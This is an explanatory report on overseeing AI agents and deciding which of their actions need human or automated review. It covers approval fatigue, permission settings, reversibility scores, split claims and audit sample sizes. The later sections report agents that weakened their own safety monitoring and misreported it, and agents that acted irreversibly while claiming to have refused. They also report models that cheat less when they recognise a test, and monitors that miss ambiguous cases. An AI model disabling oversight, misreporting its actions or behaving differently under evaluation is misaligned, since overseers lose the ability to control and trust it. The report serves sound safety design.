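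Some human reviewers rarely overrule the software. Poland used software to sort unemployed people into groups that determined what help they could get. Employment office staff could change the assigned group, but did so in about 0.6% of cases. Researchers at the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, attributed this partly to lack of time and fear of having to justify a change to a supervisor.

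ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had signed rejections of more than 300,000 claims over two months after a computer flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account. Nobody can check a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors must have caught almost none of the computer's errors.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

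*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, examines 41 policies that require some form of human oversight. Some restrict decisions made without a person, and others require that officials be able to override the software or play a meaningful part in the decision. Green argues that nearly all of these policies rely on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong and correct it without spoiling its good decisions, and that people are mostly unable to do this.

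Part of the evidence is Green's own work with Yiling Chen, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). Volunteers predicted whether defendants would break the conditions of their release and whether borrowers would repay loans. Seeing an algorithm's prediction improved their accuracy, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone. They also couldn't tell how accurate they or the algorithm had been, so they didn't know when to rely on it.

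Green also argues that oversight rules can do harm even if reviewers cause no harm themselves. Because a person is supposed to be checking the system, an agency may adopt a poor one that it would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame a junior official who had little chance of catching the mistake. Green would require an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow it.

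The argument is convincing as a criticism of untested oversight, but it doesn't prove that people are always bad at reviewing decisions, and how much they defer varies. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, in which people deferred no more to an algorithm's advice than to the same advice from a human expert. If that is typical, part of what looks like automation bias is the ordinary habit of trusting an adviser who is usually right, and a manager reviewing a good clerk's work would have the same problem.

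### Approval fatigue

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission requests, and it warned that people stop paying attention when they have to approve so many. The approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention, because most requests are harmless. If 1 request in 100 is dangerous, someone who rejects 7 in 100 may have caught the dangerous one or may have rejected only safe ones. To measure how often users catch dangerous requests, someone would have to insert requests that a careful user should refuse.

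Surveys provide some more direct evidence of unchecked work. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, published a survey of more than 1,100 developers in January 2026. Although 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. People may also check less as they get used to a system. In the American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), arbitration professionals who regularly used AI reported significantly more trust in it than those who did not. Regular users may have learned that it is reliable, or people who already trusted it may use it more.

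Reviewers pay less attention to each request when they receive more of them. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied automated reminders to 112 primary care clinicians in the United States. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. It is therefore plausible, as assumed earlier, that a lower threshold would reduce the clerks' catch rate by sending them more requests.

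Rare errors are harder to catch even when the workload stays the same. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

This suggests that improving an agent makes its reviewers worse at catching its errors. Halving the refund agent's error rate would by itself raise the break-even stake to $2,500. If the clerks' catch rate also fell from 60% to 45% because they saw so few errors, the break-even stake would rise to about $3,330. The drop to 45% is a guess, but a retailer that keeps using last year's catch rate for a better agent will probably overestimate what review is worth.

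### When review helped

In some studies, people did catch the machine's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see an algorithm's risk score when deciding which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had made the system show some wrong scores. Nobody had told the staff, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

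They had information that the score didn't fully reflect, including what the caller had said, and they were experienced and made the same kind of decision every day. By contrast, a reviewer who sees only the agent's summary of a file has no independent way to notice what the summary left out.

The MASAI trial in Sweden, which Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025, also concerned breast scans, but its software hadn't been altered to mislead radiologists, unlike in the experiment with deliberately wrong suggestions. The trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software decided whether one or two radiologists should read a scan and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists in that group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and the rate of false alarms hardly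 changed. These results show that radiologists and AI can work well together, but they don't show how often radiologists caught the software's errors.

Whether human review helps may depend mostly on who is better at the task, the person or the AI. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Working together tended to improve on both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. This fits the earlier calculation for the refund clerks, though a reviewer who knows something the agent doesn't may still help.

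A second AI system can sometimes replace the human reviewer. In 2026 Anthropic tested one that screens Claude Code's actions in place of the user. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and caught 83% of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, though the test included only 52 of these. Both rates are much better than the radiologists', but the tasks are too different for a close comparison. Anthropic built both the agent and the screening system, so the two may miss the same problems.

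When people see an AI system's advice also affects whether they follow it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways to make people think before accepting an AI system's advice, such as having them make their own choice first. People followed bad advice less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the AI's explanation, but they still sometimes followed it. They liked the most effective designs least. The AAA could try this by asking arbitrators to record a provisional decision before the system shows them its analysis. That would take some of the time the system is meant to save, but it would also show how often the system changes an arbitrator's mind.

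## Sorting and capping an AI agent's actions

A clerk can check only a small share of what an agent does, so the retailer needs a way to choose which actions to check before they take effect. Refunds seem easy to sort because every claim is for a specific amount of money. The agent may also email customers, change their records and run programs, and the harm from those actions is harder to estimate in money.

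### One action from proposal to result

Suppose the refund agent proposes to pay $1,800 to a customer who says a laptop arrived broken. The software that controls the agent takes four steps before any money moves:

1. It estimates the stakes, which are about $1,800 if the claim is false.
2. It estimates how much of that loss the retailer could recover later. For a completed bank transfer, this may be almost nothing.
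3. It compares the remaining loss with the threshold, which is $1,250 under the earlier assumptions about review.
4. It executes, delays, escalates or refuses the action.

The retailer can use one threshold for both payments and refusals by comparing it with the loss that would remain after repairs, instead of the full amount. Paying the $1,800 claim puts all of it at risk, so a clerk must approve the payment. Refusing the same claim puts only $360 at risk if the retailer repairs 80% of the loss from wrong refusals, so the agent can refuse it without approval.

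| Result | When it makes sense | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Execute | The remaining loss is below the threshold | Pay an $80 claim |
| Delay | Useful information will arrive soon and waiting does little harm | Hold a payment until the courier scans the returned parcel |
| Escalate | The remaining loss is above the threshold, or the software can't tell what the action would do | Send the $1,800 payment to a clerk |
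| Refuse | The action is unacceptable whoever asks for it | Block an email containing customers' card numbers |

Developers already use outright refusals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the automatic reviewer in its coding agent should never approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave automatic mode or run the command themselves.

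Some actions have no obvious dollar value, so the software needs another measure of stakes. Anthropic graded past coding sessions from 0, for a fully reversible change on the user's own machine, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7. A company could apply a similar scale to actions before they happen, but it would still have to decide the score at which a person must be involved.

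Reversibility is also easy to misjudge. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions an agent can take with its tools into five classes, from R0 for actions that only read information to R4 for those that disclose it to outsiders. An action belongs in R1 if the original state can be restored exactly, and in R2 if restoring it leaves a small difference that the user has accepted. Actions that the software doesn't recognise go into R4. This is a safer default than the one in Canada's questionnaire, which gives unknown answers the lowest score.

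Under this scheme, a change can be restored exactly only if someone has a full record of the earlier state, the user can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. For example, if the refund agent changes a customer's address, the retailer can put the old one back, but that doesn't bring back a parcel already sent to the wrong house.

### Sorting by fixed rules

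Fixed rules are predictable and take few resources to apply, and people can read them before the agent starts work. They fail when the name of an action doesn't reveal its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for clearing out old build files. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another, with a different build script, it deletes the source code and its history.

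Many tools come with labels that could help with this sorting. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, lets the maker of a tool mark it as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi used these labels to sort 481 tools into their own classes, and the result differed from their draft register for 118 of them. Using the labels instead of the register would have removed the approval requirement for 20 tools and added one for 41.

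The register's ratings may also be wrong. Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI system's help and agreed with only 75. Sufi put 67 of the others in a higher class, partly because Sufi made different assumptions about who might see a change and who could undo it. A company that writes its own rules should expect similar disagreements and settle them before the agent runs.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces classes with a reversibility score between 0 and 1. A person writes down which action undoes which, how confident they are in each match, and what share of the value is lost in the reversal. If they are fully confident, an action scores 0.9 when reversing it loses 10% of the value and 0.7 when it loses 30%. A series of actions gets the score of its least reversible step, and the software blocks anything below 0.8.

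This rule improved average task results in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and type of work. It helped four of the six models with airline bookings but often made stronger models perform worse, especially in retail. The test measured completed tasks, so it doesn't show how much harm the rule prevented. The score also doesn't account for stakes, so permanently deleting an empty note scores zero, just like permanently deleting a customer database. A useful rule has to combine stakes with reversibility, as the refund desk does when it multiplies the amount by the share it can't recover.

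Users weaken fixed rules over time. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands skip approval. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules so broad that they had nearly the same effect.

### Sorting by a second model

A second model can consider both the command and the user's request. In Claude Code's auto mode, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review, since version control makes the edits easy to inspect. The second model reviews other actions, such as running commands and fetching web pages. It makes a quick decision first, and reasons at length only if that decision is to block the action.

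The quick check alone missed 6.6% of real cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions, and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. With the slower check, the rates are those given earlier (17% missed and 0.4% wrongly blocked), so the developer accepted more missed cases in return for far fewer interruptions. That may be right for ordinary programming, but an organisation with more to lose could use the stricter quick check alone for its most serious actions.

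In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The reviewer never sees the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to wrongly approve an action.

OpenAI has a similar system for its coding agent, Codex. The agent works inside a sandbox, an area with limited access to files and the internet, and a separate agent reviews its requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The reviewer reviewed 720 of them and denied 7. The coding agent found a safer route after four of the denials and asked the user after the other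 three.

Anthropic also compared its reviewer with people. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests caught only about 5%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Still, the study measured the catch rate directly, unlike the high approval rates reported earlier.

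An independent test was much less favourable. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that, across 128 scenarios with ambiguous permissions, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of the risky changes were file edits, which never reached the reviewing model.

| Reviewer | Test | Share of bad actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | A clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests | 13.6% |
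| Claude Code auto mode | The same commands | 89% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 83% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Scenarios with ambiguous permissions | 19% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 90.3% |

The spread in these figures suggests that results depend at least as much on the kind of case as on the reviewer. A model can easily stop clearly dangerous commands, but it has trouble judging cases where permission is unclear. A retailer should therefore test a reviewer on the retailer's own difficult claims before relying on a developer's average.

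Automatic review is cheap enough to change the threshold. Suppose a second model costs 2 cents per claim, catches 89% of the refund agent's errors and wrongly blocks 0.4% of its correct decisions. If losses can't be recovered later, the model is worth using on any claim above about $1.44. The errors it misses would affect only about 0.2% of claims, so a $15 check by a clerk who catches 60% of them would be worthwhile only for claims above about $11,400. That limit is probably too high, because refund errors are harder to spot than dangerous commands, and the clerk may also miss the errors that the model misses. But the example shows why a retailer might use two thresholds, a low one for automatic review and a higher one for human review.

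### Sorting by the agent itself

The agent knows the most about what it is trying to do, but it is a poor judge of whether it has permission to do it. Trębacz and colleagues point out that developers train the main agent to finish the task, which pressures it to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two incidents from October 2026 in which an agent took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. Both agents had considered leaving the monitoring alone, and one later gave the user a false account of what it had done. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), the incidents happened during internal coding work, and OpenAI did not class them among its most severe. The company suggested that the agents might have been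 too persistent, with no bad intent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

The agents had already asked themselves whether they had permission, so telling them to think about it would probably not have been enough. A safer design puts the monitoring, the threshold and the permission settings where the agent can't change them.

Agents also respond to reversibility in ways that can mislead the user. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested requests that could match more than one item. In one version of the test, making the action reversible led four of 13 agents to act more often, by 21 to 44 percentage points. Acting more often would be reasonable if the agents then told the user. But in another version, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in no more than half of the runs where they acted. Users can't reverse a mistake they don't know about, so it may never be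 corrected.

*AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, found that some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. A model's ability to hold back had little to do with its skill at tasks. Newer models may be improving at both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is significantly less likely than its predecessor to make unauthorised transactions or lose data. Even so, the agent's own judgement works better as an extra reason to stop than as a reason to skip a check.

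### Permission settings and payment mandates

The limits on coding agents mostly depend on where an action takes effect, rather than on how much is at stake. The table shows several settings that Anthropic and OpenAI offer.

| Setting | What the agent can do without a person's approval |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Read files, but not change them or run most commands |
| Claude Code, Accept Edits | Also edit files and run a short list of file commands inside the working folder |
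| Claude Code, Auto | Anything that the rules or the reviewing model allow |
| Claude Code, Bypass Permissions | Almost anything |
| Codex, on-request | Anything inside the sandbox, with requests to leave it going to the user or a reviewing agent |
| Codex, full access with approvals off | Anything |

Location is a convenient stand-in for stakes because software can check it exactly, but it is sometimes wrong. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists a file-deletion command among those that Accept Edits allows inside the working folder. Version control can restore only what the user has saved to it, so an hour of work not yet saved there could be lost without anyone approving the deletion.

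OpenAI separates what Codex can do from when it must ask for approval. The sandbox blocks some actions, and the approval policy sets who may allow exceptions. This is a good arrangement because a reviewer's mistake matters only for actions the sandbox would otherwise block. The handbook describes another useful restriction, which stops a downloaded project from switching a user's copy of Claude Code into auto mode or turning off its permission checks. Otherwise, whoever wrote the project could raise the user's threshold.

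In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and it is the default on every plan in later versions. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Payments need a different kind of permission, because a shop or bank can't see the settings on a customer's agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. If the user is present, they sign for the exact goods and price, much like prior review. If the agent is to buy something later, the user signs in advance and sets conditions, such as a maximum price and a deadline. The payment network also receives a record that an agent took part. The payment company Stripe introduced a related method in 2025, in which an agent gets a payment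 token that works only with one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time.

A mandate makes it easier to settle who authorised a purchase, but it doesn't show that the purchase was good. If a user authorises up to $1,500 for a laptop, the agent can still buy a bad laptop for $1,499. The user also needs to say how many purchases the mandate covers, since a price limit alone would let the agent buy several.

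In January 2026, Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, general guidance for organisations that use agents, and the government updated it in May 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts as limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls and helping users act responsibly. The framework suggests human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making payments or permanently deleting data, but leaves each organisation to choose its own threshold. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that following the framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

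### Making actions easier to undo

An organisation can give an agent more authority without accepting more risk if it makes the agent's mistakes easier to reverse. One way is to run an action in a copy of the real environment and look at the result before keeping it. Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that does this for coding agents:

1. It saves the state of the workspace and cuts off the internet.
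2. It runs the command and records the changes, including any attempt to connect to the outside.
3. It gives a separate model a short report of these effects and the user's request.
4. It keeps the changes if that model approves, or restores the saved state and tells the agent why it didn't.

The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. Each task had a matching version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Caper reduced the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 71.6% with no approval system to 7.8%, and it blocked only 1% of the harmless versions.

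Asking a model to predict the effects worked less well. Harm fell to 3.9%, but the model also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Observing the effects therefore helped mainly by letting the system approve safe actions with confidence. With auto mode, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, but the researchers used an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so Anthropic's product may perform differently.

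Saving a copy before a risky change is simpler, and it works even if nobody notices the mistake until later. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed design for safer agents, does this before the agent overwrites or deletes a file or writes to a database. But restoring the copy can cause new damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when a colleague edits a file after the agent does. Restoring the whole file removed both the agent's mistake and the colleague's work. Merging the versions kept the good changes from both when they were in separate paragraphs, but someone had to resolve overlapping edits. The recovery share therefore tends to fall with time, as more people build on the mistaken version.

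A holding period delays the irreversible part of an action. Some email programs wait up to 30 seconds before sending a message, and since October 2024 UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer if they have good reason to suspect fraud. The retailer could hold refunds above $500 overnight while it checks for duplicate claims.

Escrow keeps money with a third party until both sides have done what they promised. If an agent orders $5,000 of stock from an unknown supplier, the escrow provider can pay the supplier once the goods arrive and otherwise return the money. This turns a payment that would be hard to recover into one that is easy to cancel. However, escrow adds a fee, makes the supplier wait for payment, and requires a clear test of delivery. It helps little with refunds, because the customer already has a claim to the money and may need it at once.

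None of these methods can take back information once it has been disclosed. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own working memory, which software can always roll back, from the outside world, which it can restore only in part. If the refund agent emails one customer's address to another, the retailer can delete its copy of the email and apologise, but the recipient has still read it. A leaked password is a little easier to remedy, since the company can replace it and prevent further use.

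Wu and colleagues saw this problem in a system that lets the agent act first and reverse its changes afterwards. On a broader set of coding tasks, 21.2% of its runs ended in harm, compared with 19.7% with no approval system, because the agent could not take back the secrets it had sent. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* also warns developers that an action may be complete before the monitor notices a problem, and that halting the agent won't undo it. Messages and disclosures therefore need a check before they are sent, even with good backups.

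### When large actions become small ones

A limit on each action fails if the agent, or someone using it, can divide a large action into small ones, as with the $6,000 refund claim split five ways to avoid review. This can also happen unintentionally, for instance when a $6,000 kitchen arrives damaged in five boxes and the order system creates a claim for each box.

Governments have dealt with this problem in public procurement for decades, because officials can avoid a competitive tender by splitting a contract. US federal purchasing rules have long forbidden officials to break up a large requirement merely to use the simpler procedures for small purchases. The EU's 2014 procurement directive also forbids a public body to divide a purchase if the effect is that it escapes the rules, unless the body has objective reasons. For recurring purchases, the body has to add up similar contracts over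 12 months.

The EU's approach is the better model for an AI agent because software can add up related payments much more reliably than it can work out why someone divided them. The directive also sensibly makes an exception for small parts of a large project, which a public body can award under simpler rules if they make up no more than 20% of the total. A company could similarly let an agent handle minor purchases for a project that a manager has already approved.

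At the refund desk, the software could add each new claim to everything it has paid the same customer over the past 12 months. If a customer has already received $400, $500 and $300, a new $200 claim would bring the total to $1,400, so the claim would go to a clerk even though it is small. The 12 months should end on the day of the claim. If the total reset every January, a customer could claim $1,200 on 31 December and another $1,200 the next day.

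The software also has to reserve the money before it pays. Otherwise two agents could both see a total of $1,000, each approve another $200 and together exceed the limit. A shared account like the one in *The Irreversibility Budget* prevents this.

Deciding which actions to group together is harder. One person can open several customer accounts, so the retailer may need to group claims by delivery address, payment card or product as well as by account. Grouping too broadly would send many honest claims to clerks, such as those from neighbours who share an address. Groups are most useful when a single fraud or mistake could explain every claim in them, because small, independent errors still cost too little to justify individual review.

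Many harmful series of actions involve no money. An agent might read a private file, which is harmless by itself, and later open a web page whose address contains the file's contents. Once an agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software assigns the highest class to any action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied this rule to recorded runs with attacks hidden in the material that the agent read. It would have required approval for the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could trace to an action, compared with 18 for a rule that required approval only for changes. It would have caught the other 11 only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have added nine approval requests to the other rule's 1,895.

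Auto mode has some protection against splitting too. It treats several linked commands as one action and examines any program the agent writes before the agent runs it. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over. But Wu and colleagues leave open how to stop an attacker who spreads a harmful change over commands that each look harmless, and neither of their tests included such an attack.

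Reviewing the whole plan may help, because the total is visible before the agent divides it into steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably reflect a preference for a different approach rather than a danger the user spotted, but they suggest that people read plans. A retailer could have a clerk approve one plan that lists 500 customers to refund for a faulty product and the $40,000 total, then let the agent make only the payments on that list.

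## How much evidence a higher limit requires

Before the retailer raises the refund desk's $1,250 limit, it needs evidence from an audit sample that the agent is accurate enough. A small sample is weak evidence, because an agent that gets 5% of claims wrong still has about an 8% chance of getting 50 in a row right.

### What a clean record proves

If the true error rate is p, the chance that auditors find no errors in n independent decisions is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out an error rate when this chance is below 5%, and the highest rate that remains is the 95% upper bound. For samples of more than about 30, this bound is close to 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends this "rule of three" for trials in which nobody had a side effect.

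The exact number of faultless cases needed to rule out an error rate of p is:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

This gives 299 cases for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Someone who wants 99% confidence needs about half as many again.

The break-even formula gives the error rate the retailer has to rule out. The table assumes, as before, that a review costs $15 and catches 60% of errors, and that the retailer can't recover any losses.

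| Proposed limit | Highest acceptable error rate | Faultless cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1,250 | 2% | 149 |
| $2,500 | 1% | 299 |
| $5,000 | 0.5% | 598 |
| $25,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

Doubling the limit takes about twice as much evidence. Requiring a perfect record is harsh, because an agent with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting 299 cases right in a row. The retailer can instead plan a larger sample that allows a few mistakes, since one error in 473 cases or two in 628 would still rule out a 1% error rate.

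A clean record is also weaker evidence if the auditors miss errors, which is why the medical guide tells researchers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects. If auditors notice only 60% of the agent's errors, the upper bound on its error rate is about 5/n, so ruling out a 1% error rate takes about 500 cases.

Utah's acne pilot shows how little an early stage can establish. If physicians find nothing wrong with the prescriptions for the first 100 patients, the error rate could still be as high as 3%. Finding no errors for the next 500 patients would rule out a rate above about 0.6%. That may be enough for acne creams, but it would be weak evidence for a drug that can kill.

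### Four errors in 200 decisions

Most audits find mistakes. If the retailer audits 200 refund decisions and finds 4 errors, its best estimate of the error rate is 2%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.5% to 5%. The break-even stake is $5,000 at a 0.5% error rate and $500 at 5%. The audit therefore can't justify raising the $1,250 limit, and a cautious retailer might lower it.

A sample ten times as large, with 40 errors in 2,000 decisions, would narrow the range to about 1.4–2.7% and the break-even stake to about $930–$1,790. The extra 1,800 audits would cost $27,000 at $15 each, so they make sense only if many claims fall in the disputed range.

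These ranges assume that the errors are independent. Suppose the retailer audits 300 claims, ten for each of 30 products, and the agent tends to get claims for the same product right or wrong together. If the correlation between errors on the same product is 0.2, the 300 claims provide only about as much evidence as 107 independent ones. Finding no errors would then rule out error rates above 2.8%, instead of above 1%.

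The auditor's mistakes also have to be independent of the agent's. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested pairs of AI agents on retail and financial tasks that included applying a refund policy. Two copies of one small model failed 39% and 37% of the tasks. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed the same task about 15% of the time, but they did so 36% of the time.

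Some of this overlap could have come from the second copy working from the first one's output, but the researchers found the same pattern when the agents couldn't see each other's work. Using a model from a different company lowered the overlap from 90% to 79%. A retailer that audits its agent with a second copy of the same model could therefore find almost no errors even if the agent is inaccurate.

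### Checking results as they arrive

A retailer that sees audit results every day will be tempted to raise the limit as soon as they look good enough. Suppose it raises the limit after 149 correct decisions in a row. If it had fixed the sample in advance, that result would rule out a 2% error rate. But an agent that gets 2% of claims wrong will produce such a run after about 960 audited decisions on average, and is certain to produce one eventually if the retailer keeps watching. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, warn that continuously checking an ordinary significance test has the same effect.

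Sequential tests avoid this problem, and one way to build them is as a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on each decision that the agent's error rate is below 2%, at odds that would be fair if it were exactly 2%. For an auditor who expects a rate of 0.5%, the rules are:

- After a correct decision, multiply the balance by 0.995/0.98, a gain of about 1.5%.
- After an error, multiply it by 0.005/0.02, a loss of 75%.

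If the true error rate is 2% or more, these bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the balance ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The retailer can check the balance as often as it likes and accept that the error rate is below 2% once the balance reaches $20.

This takes 198 decisions if there are no errors, compared with 149 for a sample fixed in advance. Each error adds about 91 decisions. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would need about 370 audited decisions on average. The extra audits are worthwhile because they make it possible to stop at any time without starting again after each mistake. When Bhardwaj and colleagues tested a method of this kind, it gave false approvals at most 4.7% of the time.

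The same method will usually reveal a terrible agent long before it could confirm an excellent one. If the auditor instead bets that the error rate is 20%, at odds that would be fair if the rate were 2%, two errors in the first nine decisions push the balance above $20. Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a firm conclusion with as few as 20 observations. A retailer can run both tests at once.

### Rare and severe errors

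The rule of three requires a very large sample when the error is rare. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. US drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

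A real fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, and then the distances become far longer:

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if the fleet has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
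| A rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row shows how much driving a fleet that really is 20% better would need to have an 80% chance of proving it. To prove it for deaths, the 100 cars would need about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock also point out that the safer the cars become, the harder it is to measure their safety, because there are fewer failures to count.

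One way around this is to measure a more common kind of harm. Road injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its cars with human drivers on injury crashes. This works only if the common failures have much the same causes as the rare ones. For example, a clinic can't learn how often its AI system misses a deadly drug interaction by counting spelling mistakes in the instructions.

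Evidence from before deployment can help too. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher argues that the mileage calculation is unrealistic because it ignores everything else people know about the car. Nobody would put the car on the road without good reasons to think it was safe, so the calculation should measure how much the driving adds to that confidence. The researcher accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on how confident people were initially.

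Suppose an AI system makes a dangerous mistake in either 1 of every 100 prescriptions or 1 of every 10,000, and its first 300 prescriptions contain no such mistake. A clinic that initially gave the higher rate a 20% chance should now give it about 1%, while one that started at 90% should still give it 31%. Two sensible clinics could therefore set different limits from the same record, and each should be able to explain its starting estimate.

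### From small claims to large ones

The retailer has plenty of evidence about small claims, but it needs evidence about large ones to raise the limit. If the agent makes more mistakes on large claims, as in the earlier example, checking thousands more small ones won't reveal it. Zhou and colleagues therefore count a system as robust only if it performs well enough on every sufficiently large group of cases, whatever its average performance.

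Large claims are also scarce. If the retailer gets 20 claims a month for around $5,000, collecting the 598 faultless cases needed for a $5,000 limit would take two and a half years. The retailer can speed this up by giving the agent claims that clerks have decided, as long as auditors check the answers independently. It can also raise the limit in small steps and audit mostly the claims just above the current limit, which are more common and more like those it already understands.

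### From tests to live use

Developers can run thousands of tests before release, but the results may not carry over to live use, partly because models can often tell when they are in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the models picked out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, and newer models did better than older ones from the same developer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI) found that GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

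A model that recognises a test may behave more safely, less safely or no differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied behaved less safely in tests than in comparable live situations. Telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions.

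One recent model seems to cheat less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs normally, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The results are very tentative, according to peralice, and come from a single task. But a retailer that relied on the 7% figure would have underestimated cheating by a factor of nearly five.

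Developers don't always report how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that the company gave little or no indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

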